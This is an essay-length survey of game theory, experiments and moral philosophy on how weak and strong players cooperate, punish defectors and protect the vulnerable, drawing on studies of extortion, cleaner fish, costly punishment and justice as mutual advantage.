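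The weak player does worse if it can be replaced, since it may get only one chance. If the strong player can take the offer to someone new each round, with the same 10% loss for each delay, a weak player who accepts a third of the time averages only 1.3 points. Accepting this rarely deters unfair offers only if the other weak players follow the same rule. If the next one will accept at once, the strong player still gets 5.4 points after a refusal, more than it would get from a fair offer. Yudkowsky says that the calculation must therefore include the other player's opportunities elsewhere. Selling half as many goods at an unfair price doesn't deter a buyer who can get the other half next door.

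One commenter on Yudkowsky's post proposed a gentler rule, which gives each player the share that the other player thinks is fair for them. If one player thinks 12 each is fair, and the other thinks the fair split is 11 for the first player and 13 for the second, they get 11 and 12. Both do better than with Yudkowsky's compromise of 10 and 11. But the second player gets 12 however much it claims, so it loses nothing by making a more selfish claim. Another commenter objected that even a slightly spiteful player would then make whichever claim hurts the other most. Yudkowsky's rule prevents this by lowering a player's own payoff each time it demands more.

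None of these rules determines what is fair. Yudkowsky assumes that the players already have some method of deciding this, because their payoffs needn't be on a common scale. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017), which formalises the idea, likewise gives each player a set of outcomes that the player doesn't regard as exploitation. If the strong player wrongly believes that the weak one would settle for 4, it may keep offering 4 and lose part of the gains each time. The weak player therefore benefits from making its rule known.

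### Being known to be inflexible

Press and Dyson's extortioner wins because it doesn't adapt and its partner does. The weak player may be able to reverse this by keeping its own strategy fixed and making the extortioner adapt. Chen and Fu look for fixed strategies that make an extortioner earn less the more it demands, which they call "unbending".

In one such strategy, the weak player always cooperates after the strong player cooperates. After the strong player defects, the weak player cooperates 1/8 of the time if it cooperated in that round, and 1/4 of the time if it defected too. With Axelrod's payoffs, this keeps the weak player's average score twice as far below 3 as the strong player's. An extortioner with a factor of 3 then gets 2.2 points a round and the weak player gets 1.4. With a factor of 2, they get 2.33 and 1.67. As the factor approaches 1, both scores approach 3, so a strong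 player who cares only about its own score should stop extorting. Until it does, a weak player facing a factor of 3 gets about 0.5 points a round less than it would by giving in.

If both players adapt, much of the outcome depends on who adapts faster. Chen and Fu find that unbending players can still bring about fair cooperation while learning, as long as they stay partly unbending.

In *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality: The Tyranny of the Weak*, Gilboa and Samet (1989) show that a less capable player can sometimes get more than a fair share. Their weak player has to use a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of internal states. Each state determines the machine's next move, and the opponent's move determines which state comes next. Tit-for-tat, for example, needs only two states. The strong player has no such limit. They prove that the strong player has a strategy that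 does at least as well as any other against every machine of the type they allow, and that the weak player can sometimes exploit this to "blackmail" the strong one.

The machine below shows how this can work with Axelrod's payoffs.

| State | Weak player's move | Next state if the strong player cooperates | Next state if the strong player defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defect | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Cooperate | 1 | 3 |
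| 3 | Defect | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | Defect | 1 | 4 |

If the strong player always cooperates, the machine alternates between its first two states, and the strong player averages 1.5 points a round while the weak one averages 4. The strong player would average only 1 by always defecting. It would average 1.25 by defecting whenever the machine cooperates, because it would get 5 points once every four rounds and nothing in the others. A strong player who understands the machine will therefore always cooperate. The strong player might have prevented this by convincing the weak one beforehand that it would never give in, but once the machine is in place, refusing only lowers its own score.

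The weak player's inflexibility helps it only if the strong player can find out what its machine does. Gilboa and Samet's machines can get from any state to any other, so the strong player can experiment without provoking permanent retaliation. Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, show that the experiments can still take a very long time. They describe machines that defect until the opponent plays a particular sequence of moves, like a combination lock. For any method of searching, there is a lock with 21 states that the strong player won't open in about the first million rounds. The weak player gains nothing from its inflexibility during that time, so it should make its demand easy to discover.

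Waiting can help a strong player against a person who is only pretending to be inflexible, but not against a real machine, which will never change. For the machine to work, the strong player must also gain something by going along with it. Gilboa and Samet show that in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the strong player can hold the machine's average payoff to no more than its owner could have guaranteed against any opponent.

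The result also requires the strong player to keep playing the same machine. If it could leave for a partner who cooperates fairly, it would get 3 points a round instead of 1.5. Even a weak player who insists on 3 points each could be replaced by one who accepts extortion and lets the strong player have 3.73. The weak player can hold out for 3 each only if the strong player would have to give up at least 0.73 points a round to find and keep that other partner.

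## Does punishing a defector work when the players are unequal?

Besides withholding help, as tit-for-tat does, some players can give up points of their own to make a defector lose points. Researchers call this costly punishment, or simply punishment. Here, a strong player is one who can take away more points for each point given up.

In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) gave people both options. In their game, two cooperators earn 1 point each and two defectors earn nothing. If only one player defects, the defector earns 3 points and the other loses 2. This is the donation game with b = 3 and c = 2. After seeing each other's moves, each player can spend 1 point to punish the other. The punishment takes away 4 points if the punisher is strong and 1 if the punisher is weak.

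| Response to a defector | Effect on the player who responds | Effect on the defector |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding help for one round | Saves 2 points | Loses 3 points |
| Punishment by a strong player | Spends 1 point | Loses 4 points |
| Punishment by a weak player | Spends 1 point | Loses 1 point |

Only the strong player's punishment is large enough to cancel the 2 points gained by defecting. But each player's help is worth 3 points, so withholding it hurts a defector just as much whether the player withholding it is weak or strong.

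Punishment lets a player go on cooperating, which avoids tit-for-tat's cycles of retaliation. A strong player could cooperate in every round and punish more than half of the other's defections. The defector would then lose more than 2 points per defection on average, so defecting would leave it worse off. A weak player can't rely on punishment alone, because even if it punishes every defection, each one still leaves the defector 1 point better off.

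A selfish player also needs a reason to punish. In a single game, the punisher loses a point and gets nothing back, so the threat to punish is not credible, because carrying it out would be against the punisher's interest. In a long game, each extra round in which the partner cooperates is worth 3 points to the punisher, so punishing is worthwhile if it produces, on average, more than a third of a round of extra cooperation.

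The partner may also punish back, and a weak punisher loses more when that happens. If the chance of retaliation is one in four, a strong player loses 1.25 points on average by punishing a weak partner, compared with 2 points for a weak player who punishes a strong one. Bone and colleagues therefore expected most punishment to be by strong players against weak ones, as biologists had suggested for animals that live in dominance hierarchies.

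### Cleaner fish

The best-known animal example is the cleaner fish *Labroides dimidiatus*, which eats parasites off the skin of other fish, its "clients". It would rather eat the client's mucus, but a client often leaves when a cleaner bites it. When a male and a female clean a client together, they face something close to a prisoner's dilemma, because only the one that bites gets the mucus, but both lose the client if it leaves.

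Raihani, Grutter and Bshary (2010), in *Punishers Benefit From Third-Party Punishment in Fish*, replaced the client with a plastic plate that held fish flakes and prawn. Cleaners prefer prawn, but the experimenters took the plate away as soon as a fish ate any. The males, which are larger, chased their partners more often when the female had caused the plate to be removed. When the plate came back a minute later, females that the male had chased were less likely to eat prawn, and the males got more food. When a partition kept the male from chasing, the female's behaviour didn't improve. The study used only eight pairs, but the comparison with the partition is good evidence that chasing caused the change.

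Female cleaner fish don't punish males that cheat. Raihani, Grutter and Bshary (2012), in *Female cleaner fish cooperate more with unfamiliar males*, paired each of 24 females with her usual male partner and with an unfamiliar male about his size. The unfamiliar males were more aggressive, and the females cooperated more with them. Half an hour to an hour after a male chased a female, the chase no longer made a significant difference to whether she cheated. Cleaners have about 2,300 interactions with clients a day, however, so a male may almost immediately regain what he loses by chasing a female.

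The males' strength let them punish females, but they were harshest on those close to their own size. Females of this species can turn into males, so a large female may become a rival. The males were more tolerant of small females, who cooperated less.

Females also seem to respond to the risk of punishment. McAuliffe, Drayton and colleagues (2021), in *Cleaner fish are sensitive to what their partners can and cannot see*, let a female feed alone while her partner waited behind a clear or an opaque partition. Females ate an average of 4.5 flakes before taking prawn when their partner could see them, and 3.6 when he couldn't. The difference was larger for females with more punitive partners. But males punished cheating whether or not they had seen it, perhaps by reacting to how the female behaved afterwards.

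Like cleaner fish, the cichlid *Neolamprologus savoryi* uses punishment. Researchers at Osaka Metropolitan University found that dominant breeders punish their subordinate helpers, who then help more.

### People who can punish equally

Punishment was less successful in *Winners don't punish* (Dreber, Rand and colleagues, 2008), which tested it on 104 people in Boston. The participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which each round had a 75% chance of being followed by another. In some sessions, they could punish instead of cooperating or defecting. Everyone could punish equally hard, giving up 1 point to make the other player lose 4.

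| Value of help that costs 1 point | Cooperation without punishment | Cooperation with punishment | Share of moves that were punishments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 21% | 52% | 7.6% |
| 3 points | 43% | 60% | 5.8% |

The option to punish made people cooperate more, but it didn't significantly change their average earnings, because punishment lowers the earnings of both the punisher and the target. The people who punished most tended to earn the least. In the sessions where help was worth 2 points, none of the five highest earners punished anyone.

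To check whether the high earners had just been lucky enough to meet cooperative partners, Dreber and colleagues looked at what people did after a partner had defected. High earners tended to defect in return, as tit-for-tat would, while low earners tended to punish. Some punishments led to several rounds of mutual punishment. Dreber and colleagues concluded that costly punishment may have evolved for something other than cooperation, such as forcing weaker individuals to submit.

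No game in this experiment lasted more than nine rounds, so a punisher had little time to recover the cost. *In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) cites evidence that punishment can be worth its cost in a long game if the target can't take revenge. A strong player whose partner is afraid to retaliate seems best placed to benefit.

### People who can't punish equally

Bone and colleagues tested this with 120 people in London. Each person was either weak or strong throughout and played two games, one with a partner of the same type and one with a partner of the other. The games lasted 50 rounds, but the players knew only that there would be between 20 and 100. The players saw the labels "type 1" and "type 2" rather than "weak" and "strong". A player could sit out any round, so that a strong partner couldn't force a weak one to keep playing on bad terms.

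| | Weak, facing weak | Weak, facing strong | Strong, facing weak | Strong, facing strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 70% | 77% | 78% | 84% |
| Punished a defector after cooperating | 25% | 31% | 59% | 39% |
| Punished a defector after also defecting | 7% | 11% | 27% | 23% |
| Punished a cooperator | 3% | 4% | 9% | 5% |
| Retaliated | 0% | 21% | 0% | 24% |
| Sat the round out | 12% | 19% | 4% | 8% |

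As expected, strong players punished more than weak players did, and they punished weak partners most. A weak player who defected on a cooperating strong partner lost an average of 2.4 points to punishment, slightly more than the 2 points they gained by defecting. But weak players also punished strong partners more often than they punished weak ones, the opposite of what Bone and colleagues had predicted.

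Bone and colleagues counted players as retaliating if they were punished by a partner for defecting and punished that partner in the next round, even though the partner had cooperated. Weak players did this in 21% of cases to strong partners, who could hurt them most, while strong players never did it to weak ones. But the whole experiment had only 107 opportunities to retaliate, too few to prove that nobody ever retaliates against a weak punisher.

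Punishment also failed to make defectors cooperate. The next table shows how often players cooperated in the round after they defected on a cooperator.

| Defector | Cooperated next if the partner didn't punish | Cooperated next if the partner punished |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 43% | 35% |
| Strong, with a weak partner | 59% | 61% |
| Strong, with a strong partner | 71% | 22% |

Punishment had a clear effect only in the last row, where it made things worse. Whether the partner had cooperated mattered much more. After defecting, players returned to cooperation 48% of the time if their partner had cooperated in that round, and 10% of the time if their partner had defected too. Punishment by a partner who had also defected made no meaningful difference.

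One weakness of these comparisons is that players chose when to punish, and they may have saved punishment for the partners least likely to change. Two players who both defect may also already be on bad terms, so the partner's last move may not explain the whole gap between 48% and 10%. We would also expect this gap if people played something like tit-for-tat, since they would copy a partner's cooperation without any punishment.

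Bone and colleagues suggest that a strong player's punishment may provoke people because it can look like an attempt to get ahead. A strong punisher gives up 1 point and the target loses 4, so the punisher gains 3 points relative to the target. When a weak player punishes, both players lose 1 point. Bone and colleagues also describe an experiment by Nikiforakis, Oechssler and Shah (2014) in which senior workers could tell junior partners how much to invest and punish those who disobeyed. The juniors didn't obey when they knew that the senior was exploiting them, but were more likely to obey when they knew less about what the senior earned.

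### Letting people cooperate a little more or less

In the 2015 game, a player could only cooperate or defect, so a defector who was already going to cooperate in the next round couldn't respond to punishment by cooperating more. Female cleaner fish can, by spending more time eating parasites. Bone, Wallace and colleagues therefore ran a new experiment, reported in *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner’s Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment* (2016), in which another 120 people chose how long to cooperate, from zero to five seconds.

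The round ended at the shorter of the two times the players chose. Each player got 1 point for every second until then, and the player who chose the shorter time got a bonus of 6 points. If both chose the same time, they split the bonus. Two players who both chose five seconds got 8 points each. If one of them chose four seconds instead, that player got 10 and the other got 4. Players still gave up 1 point to punish, but now a strong player's punishment took away 6 points and a weak player's took away 1.

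| | Weak, facing weak | Weak, facing strong | Strong, facing weak | Strong, facing strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median seconds of cooperation | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Punished a less cooperative partner | 19% | 14% | 41% | 30% |
| Punished a more cooperative partner | 3% | 7% | 17% | 16% |
| Sat the round out | 1% | 7% | 1% | 2% |

This time the weak punished strong partners less than weak ones, so punishment was more clearly directed down the hierarchy. But people who had cooperated less than their partner were still no more likely to increase their cooperation after being punished, whether they or their partner were strong or weak. They did retaliate, and there was no clear sign that the weak retaliated less against the strong.

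The size of the punishment may be part of the reason. A player who chose four seconds against a strong partner's five ended up with 4 points after punishment, instead of the 8 they could have had by matching the partner. But the partner, who gave up points to punish, ended up with 3, so someone who cared mainly about beating the partner had no reason to stop defecting. The strongest punishment also meant a loss of only 12 pence, compared with 24 pence in 2015.

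A female cleaner fish that fights back against a larger male risks much more than the players in the experiments did. She can't know how badly he will hurt her, and the fight could escalate or even kill her. The players knew exactly what a punishment would cost, and nobody could make it harsher. Bone and colleagues suggest testing punishments that start small and grow if the partner keeps defecting. They also wonder whether the neutral labels kept people from feeling dominant or subordinate.

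### The threat and the punishment

People in both experiments cooperated more when their partner was strong, although the statistical evidence from 2016 was modest. Bone and colleagues think the threat of a strong punishment may have deterred people from defecting, even though the punishment itself had no useful effect on them.

This would also explain why cooperation rose so much in Dreber and colleagues' sessions with punishment while the punishers themselves did badly. When a threat works, there is nothing to punish, so researchers see punishment only where the threat has failed, often with people it was never likely to deter. In *The role of threats in animal cooperation*, Cant (2010) reviews evidence that hidden threats limit selfishness in some animal groups but seem ineffective in others, and observes that people rarely need to carry out the threats that influence behaviour.

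Players may also cooperate for reasons other than fear. In the mixed pairs, strong players cooperated about as much as their weak partners, although they had little to fear from them. Bone and colleagues suggest that the strong expected the weak to cooperate and responded in kind. None of the experiments tested a strong player who never punishes. Such a player might still benefit from the threat of punishment until partners noticed that it was empty.

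### Unequal punishers in a group

In a group, withholding help hurts the cooperators as well as the defector. Punishment can single out the defector, so it may be more useful, and one strong punisher might be enough. Axelrod argued in 1997 that a few very powerful actors can often establish a pattern of behaviour by themselves.

Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace (2010), in *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, tested unequal punishers in a public goods game. In each unequal group, one of the four members could punish more effectively than the other three. Nikiforakis and colleagues thought this could help or hurt cooperation. A single strong member would know that punishing was their job, so people would be less likely to leave it to each other. But that member would also have less to fear from the others, and the group would depend on whether one person cared about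 cooperation.

In the group experiment, unequal groups cooperated about as much as equal groups with the same average punishing power, and did about as well overall. The strong members contributed about as much as the weak, so they didn't use their safety to free-ride. They punished more and still earned more than the others. Punishers in Dreber and colleagues' experiment earned little, but the comparison isn't fair because, as Bone and colleagues point out, players in the group experiment never learned who had punished them and so couldn't retaliate.

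In the evolutionary model of *Hypocrisy and Corruption*, large differences in power allow a powerful, selfish minority to punish everyone else into altruism. The more recent *Punishment in bipartite societies* (2026) models a population split into two subgroups, one of which punishes less effectively and loses more payoff by doing so. Its members need a higher return on contributions to reach the same level of cooperation as the dominant subgroup.

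When group members differ in what they can give or gain, punishment can also make them contribute different amounts. In *Enforcement of Contribution Norms in Public Good Games with Heterogeneous Populations*, Reuben and Riedl found that without punishment, contributions in all groups drifted towards zero. With punishment, strong and stable differences in contributions emerged. People who weren't involved disagreed about what a fair contribution was, so members may also disagree about whether a punishment is justified or bullying.

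### Do people punish the powerful?

Outside the laboratory, people can confront an offender or do something less risky. In *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life* (Molho, Tybur and colleagues, 2020), 257 people in the Netherlands reported each evening for two weeks on behaviour they considered wrong. They told someone else about the offence in 44% of cases, confronted the offender in 35%, and avoided the offender in 35%.

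People with less power than the offender were less likely to confront the offender and more likely to gossip or keep away. Power here meant access to resources or the ability to impose costs, so it covers more than the ability to punish. They didn't seem to mind the offence any less. If anything, they felt more like excluding a powerful offender than a weak one. Avoiding someone is a way of withholding cooperation, so their behaviour was closer to tit-for-tat than to costly punishment.

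Bone and colleagues cite a field study of littering that supports the same conclusion. Both men and women were more likely to confront female litterers than male ones, and the reason people most often gave for not confronting a litterer was fear of retaliation.

People who have nothing to fear may be harsher on the powerful. In all three studies in *The effect of wrongdoer's status on observer punishment recommendations*, people recommended stricter punishment for a wrongdoer of high social status than for one of low status. In the third study, the average recommendations were 4.9 for high status and 4.2 for low status. People who believed more strongly that the world is just also tended to recommend stricter punishment.

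But *Himpathy and status*, which dealt with sexual harassment, found no significant overall effect of the perpetrator's status on recommended punishment in its third study. People who were more favourable to social hierarchy recommended milder punishments in general. The effect of status may also have depended on this attitude, but including a few outlying participants weakened that result. Status also isn't the same as the power to punish. So people probably do confront the powerful less, but it isn't clear that they think the powerful deserve harsher or milder punishment.

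### What each player should do

A weak player who faces a strong defector has little to gain from costly punishment. In the 2015 game, the punishment was too mild to make defecting unprofitable, and strong defectors were no more likely to cooperate after it. Withholding help hurts the defector more than punishment does and saves the weak player points. The weak player doesn't have to withhold help after every defection. By the earlier formula, 1 − c/(wb), either player in this game can overlook up to about a third of the other's defections when w is close to 1.

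The weak player has more trouble deterring defection if the strong player's help is also worth more. In the unequal donation game with b = 1, c = 0.4, α = 0.6 and w = 0.9, the strong player gains 0.4 points by defecting and loses only 0.36 if the weak player then withholds help for one round. If the weak player also took away 0.05 points after each defection, the strong player would lose more than it gained. Even if the weak player had to give up a point for each point it took away, it would lose only 0.05 points per punishment, compared with the 1.2 points a round it gets from mutual cooperation. But the strong player gets nothing from mutual cooperation in this example, so it would leave if it had any better alternative. People may also respond to the punishment with anger instead of weighing gains and losses.

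In theory, a strong player risks little by punishing a weak defector, who can take away only 1 point in return. But the 2015 experiment gives little reason to do it. The strong player lost a point by punishing, which didn't get the weak defector to cooperate again and led to retaliation in about a fifth of the cases where Bone and colleagues could look for it. Players were also more likely to sit out the next round after a punishment, and the strong player loses another point for each round of mutual cooperation missed this way.

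The strong player would usually do better to keep cooperating after a first defection and withhold help if the defections continue. Its partner will know it could be punished, which alone seems to discourage some defection. Punishing looks more promising when the target can't safely fight back, as with the cleaner fish, or when withholding help would hurt the whole group. Even then, the strong player should be cooperating itself, because people in the 2015 experiment didn't respond to punishment from a partner who had also defected.

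## Who protects a player too weak to repay or retaliate?

Here, a weak player is someone who can't punish and whose help is worth nothing to the other player, so withholding it doesn't deter defection. In the unequal donation game, a player is in this position when α reaches 1. A selfish strong player then has no reason to help, however long the game lasts, unless other people respond to how the weak player fares.

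### Humane treatment and justice

David Hume, in *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), imagined a species of rational creatures living among people but so much weaker, in body and mind, that they could never resist or make anyone feel their resentment. Hume thought that the laws of humanity would require people to give them "gentle usage", but that people would owe them no justice and they could have no rights or property. The example is part of his argument that justice exists only because it is useful to the public, and people would gain nothing by restraining themselves towards creatures that could never retaliate.

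Hume added that European settlers had been tempted to see the native peoples of the Americas in this way, and had often treated them without justice or humanity. The stronger side usually judges for itself whether the weaker side can resist, and it has something to gain by deciding that the weaker side can't.

In *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerablity Objection* (2019), the economist Robert Sugden defends Hume against the charge of abandoning the weak. He points out that Hume's earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* treats duties of humanity as real moral obligations. A father must look after his children, and a rich man must give some of what he doesn't need to people in want. British parishes at the time had a legal duty to support the destitute, funded by local property taxes. For Hume, self-interest first leads people to adopt the rules of justice, while sympathy leads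 them to be humane, so duties of humanity offer little protection to a weak player whose partner has no sympathy.

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) tries to derive morality from what rational people would agree to for their own benefit. Gauthier accepted that animals, the unborn and people disabled from birth fall "beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". Peter Vallentyne, quoted in Van Schoelandt's *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* (2022), explains that able adults could get whatever such beings have to offer without their agreement. In reply to readers whose moral intuitions conflict with this conclusion, Gauthier asked what weight those intuitions could have if morality is part of rational choice.

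Critics say that a theory which gives the most vulnerable people no claim on anyone can't be a theory of justice. Philosophers call this the Vulnerability Objection. Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable*, notes that few people are completely unable to contribute. The objection also covers people who contribute something but less than they need, and people who threaten no one, so nobody gains by making peace with them.

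### Making neglect costly

In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, Vanderschraaf (2011) replied that the objection relies on the unnecessary assumption that only contributors may share in the benefits of cooperation. A society of self-interested people could instead require everyone who can contribute to do so. People who can help each other would then refuse to deal with anyone who neglected the vulnerable.

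Vanderschraaf uses a repeated game to show that this is possible. Eriksson describes the version in Vanderschraaf's later book, *Strategic Justice* (2019). In each round, every member meets a partner, usually a different one from last time. One of the two is the provider, who produces a good and decides how much of it to offer the other, the recipient. An active recipient can accept the offer or destroy the whole good, but an inactive recipient can do nothing. Roles are random, so a provider in one round may be an inactive recipient in another.

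Everyone starts out innocent. A provider who offers less than half to an innocent partner becomes guilty. Inactive recipients make no offers, so being inactive never makes anyone guilty.

| | Partner is innocent | Partner is guilty |
|---|---|---|
| **Provider** | Offer half | Offer nothing |
| **Active recipient** | Accept any offer | Destroy the good |

An example shows how patient people must be for this to work. Suppose the whole good is worth 1 to a single person and half of it is worth 0.7, because the first portion matters most. Half the members provide in each round, and one recipient in five is inactive. A provider who keeps everything from an inactive partner gains 0.3 at once. Innocent members get 0.7 in every round, whatever their role. A guilty member gets only 0.1 on average, since the sole chance to enjoy the good comes when that member provides and the partner is inactive.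 Guilt therefore loses the provider 0.6 a round. With a continuation probability of w, the expected number of further rounds is w/(1 − w), so sharing is at least as good as neglect when

0.3 ≤ 0.6w/(1 − w), which means w ≥ 1/3.

The members also have a reason to want this rule. If providers shared only with active recipients, each member would average 0.66 a round instead of 0.7, because members would lose more by getting nothing while helpless than they would gain by occasionally keeping the whole good. This advantage depends on the first half of the good being worth more than the second. If both halves were worth the same, the two rules would give everyone the same average.

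Vanderschraaf considers an unlucky provider whose partners are always inactive, and who therefore gives the most to people who can't respond. Eriksson reports that even this provider gains from sharing with everybody if the provider is also inactive more than about 29% of the time.

### Leaving the permanently weak out

The people in this example protect the helpless because they expect to be helpless themselves. Eriksson objects that this gives them no reason to protect someone who will never be a provider. If the inactive recipients are always the same people, the able members average 0.73 a round by sharing only with each other and 0.70 by sharing with everybody. They would do best with a rule that protects the temporarily ill but excludes the permanently disabled.

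Sharing with everybody is still an equilibrium in this case if w is at least about 0.34, because a provider who neglected a disabled person would lose more from the others' response than they gained. But ignoring the disabled is also an equilibrium, because nobody gains by being the only one to share with them. Eriksson argues that Vanderschraaf never explains why self-interested people would choose to punish neglect when they would all be better off tolerating it.

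Sugden describes a simpler game that makes the cost to the able easier to see. He based it on a practice from before the welfare state, when workmates in some British working-class communities took up a collection for anyone too sick or injured to work. In each round, one randomly chosen worker is sick, and each of the others decides whether to contribute. Everyone begins in good standing. A worker who fails to contribute to a sick person in good standing loses good standing, and regains it by making the next contribution the rule requires. Some workers are vulnerable, meaning they fall sick as often as the rest but can never contribute. Under the inclusive version of the rule, they are always in good standing.

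Suppose there are n workers, of whom m are vulnerable, and a contribution costs c and is worth b to the person who receives it. Skipping a contribution saves c. The worker then has a 1/n chance of being the next to fall sick, and would lose (n − 1 − m)b in help. Allowing for the chance of falling sick again before regaining good standing, contributing is worthwhile when

w ≥ nc/((n − 1 − m)b + c).

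The table uses ten workers, with b = 3 and c = 1.

| Vulnerable workers | Lowest w that sustains aid to everybody | Able worker's average gain per round, aiding everybody | Able worker's average gain per round, excluding the vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 6 | none below 1 | 0 | 0.6 |

With three vulnerable workers, an able worker gains 0.9 a round from the inclusive scheme, much better than with no scheme. But the worker would gain 1.2 if the vulnerable were left out, and that narrower scheme would last with w as low as 0.45. Once six of the ten are vulnerable, the able workers no longer gain anything by including them, and self-interest alone can't sustain the inclusive scheme.

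Sugden agrees with Eriksson that the vulnerable and the able don't benefit each other in this game. Two farmers might start helping with each other's harvest, but neither would make that deal with someone who could never help in return. Sugden thinks the inclusive rule could still arise from a scheme that able people had set up for themselves. It is a small step from "everyone who is not sick should contribute" to "everyone who is not sick should contribute if they can", and people may take it out of humanity. Self-interest then keeps the rule going, because anyone who breaks it loses their own insurance. People also come to resent those who break it, which makes following it feel like a duty.

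So sympathy might be needed only to choose the rule, and self-interest could maintain it. This seems to me the most plausible reading of these games, though protection of the weak would then depend on how the rule began.

Other philosophers have tried to show that the vulnerable do contribute. Eriksson grants that many disabled people do, and that society partly determines who is disabled, since someone who can't walk can do far more where there are ramps. But self-interested people would build the ramps only if the extra contributions were worth more to them than the expense. Almost anyone can contribute by obeying the law, yet self-interested people would reward a person for this only if that person could do real damage by breaking it. Some writers suggest that vulnerable people give love to those who support them. Eriksson replies that relying on this would put them at the mercy of whoever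 they had to please, and would exclude anyone who was hard to love.

Excluding the permanently vulnerable also requires knowing who they are. If able people couldn't tell a lasting disability from a temporary illness, they would have to protect everyone with either condition or no one. Eriksson thinks the two are usually easy to tell apart today, but that distinguishing them may not have been worth the effort for most of human evolution, which could explain why people feel they should share with the vulnerable in general.

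Van Schoelandt distinguishes three complaints: that justice based on mutual advantage can't protect the vulnerable, that it doesn't guarantee their protection, and that it probably won't protect them. Vanderschraaf's game answers the first, since one example is enough to show that protection is possible. Van Schoelandt accepts that no theory of this kind can guarantee protection, and leaves the third complaint to research on the conditions that make it more or less likely. Vanderschraaf worried instead that the theory could include too much, because once people needn't contribute to be included, the same reasoning might require a society to protect embryos and some animals.

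### A simulation with avengers

Joseph Chu wrote a simulation in which bystanders respond to attacks on others. Players meet in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and their points are also their power. A difference in power changes the payoffs, and a player whose points fall to zero dies. Anyone who defects first against a non-aggressor becomes an aggressor, which everyone can see in later matches.

Besides Opportunist, which exploits weaker players, two strategies matter most here:

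- Avenger cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for good. It also retaliates against known aggressors, even when they attacked somebody else.
- Enforcer plays tit-for-tat, but opens by defecting if the other player is a known aggressor.

Chu calls a strategy nice if it never defects first against a player who isn't an aggressor. In the default version, 60 of the 150 players are nice. About 15 of those 60 (one in four) survive to round 200, compared with fewer than 1% of the others. When Chu ran 50 Avengers against 50 Opportunists, about 25 Avengers and no Opportunists survived on average.

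Without Avengers, a single Opportunist sometimes outlives everybody else, even when there are Enforcers. Chu didn't know why Enforcers aren't enough to prevent this. A likely reason is that an Enforcer sometimes helps a known aggressor, which an Avenger never does. When a stronger Enforcer meets an Opportunist that is a known aggressor, the Enforcer defects and the Opportunist cooperates. They then take turns defecting, as two tit-for-tat players do after an accidental defection, so the Enforcer helps the aggressor every second round.

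In another version, Chu replaced the public label with alliances. Two players become allies when they both cooperate, unless they are already enemies. A player who attacks first becomes an enemy of the victim and all the victim's allies. The nice players still won the vast majority of the time. Chu then added false accusations, so that half of the time the others mistook the victim of a first attack for the attacker. Opportunists won slightly more often and slightly fewer players survived, but the nice alliance still usually won. According to Chu, this is because aggressors keep attacking their own allies, and the others eventually identify them correctly.

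These results are more encouraging for the weak as a group than for any one of them. Even in the matches between Avengers and Opportunists, half of the Avengers died, and a player with few points is the least likely to survive until the others deal with the aggressors. Unlike Hume's creatures, a weak player in Chu's simulation can gain points and later help to punish someone, so an ally who protects it may get something back.

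Chu hoped that the result might give future AI systems a reason to cooperate with people weaker than themselves, but accepted that such a simple model may not apply to the real world. It leaves out uncertainty and accidental defections, and Chu had not yet analysed the results rigorously. Chu also worried that more competent people might already have considered and rejected the idea. One reader asked why players would use first aggression to decide whom to shun. Chu answered that doing so greatly improves their chances of survival, but this is only a reason to have some common rule against aggressors. Eriksson's objection applies here too, because players who avenged attacks only on useful allies might survive just as well.

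### What the bystanders need

Neither model requires a protector who is stronger than the aggressor. But the protectors do need to know whom to act against, have something the aggressor can lose, and be willing to accept a loss themselves.

In Vanderschraaf's game, people need to know both whether a provider refused to share and whether the recipient was guilty, because refusing a guilty partner is allowed. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (2016) discusses the same problem in models where people help those with a good reputation. The simplest rule, Scoring, gives a bad name to anyone who refuses help, even to a wrongdoer. Earlier researchers identified eight especially successful rules, the "leading eight", all of which let a good person refuse to help a bad one and keep a good name. But keeping track of both people's reputations may be too demanding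 in practice.

Missing information makes protection harder to sustain but doesn't necessarily rule it out. If neglectful providers in the earlier example escaped blame half the time, the lowest workable w would rise from 1/3 to 1/2. Accidents could do more damage when guilt is permanent. A player who wrongly defects by accident in one round out of a hundred has a 13% chance of a clean record after 200 rounds. By then most players would be guilty, and an Avenger would be defecting against them. Accidents do less damage under Sugden's rule, because a single contribution restores a worker's good standing.

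The aggressor must also depend on the bystanders. In Vanderschraaf's game, any active recipient can destroy a guilty provider's good alone, so no provider is strong enough to ignore the others. Suppose recipients couldn't do this, and the only penalty for guilty members was that other providers stopped sharing with them. A guilty member would then keep the whole good when providing and get nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.5 a round. That is still 0.2 less than innocent members get, so sharing remains an equilibrium if w is at least 0.6. But someone strong enough to always be the provider would get 1 a round by neglecting the weak and 0.7 by sharing, so sharing would not be worthwhile for them however patient they were. In Chu's simulation, a lone Opportunist that has taken enough points from its victims may be in a similar position.

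Only one of the two penalties in Vanderschraaf's game benefits the player who imposes it. A provider who refuses to share with a guilty partner keeps the whole good, but a recipient who destroys a guilty provider's good by refusing an offer of half loses 0.7. Under the rules as Eriksson describes them, accepting the offer doesn't make the recipient guilty, so a selfish recipient would accept and the threat to refuse isn't credible. A stricter rule could make anyone who accepts such an offer guilty too. With the same numbers, recipients would then have a reason to refuse if w is at least 0.54, but everyone would also have to keep track of who had dealt with whom.

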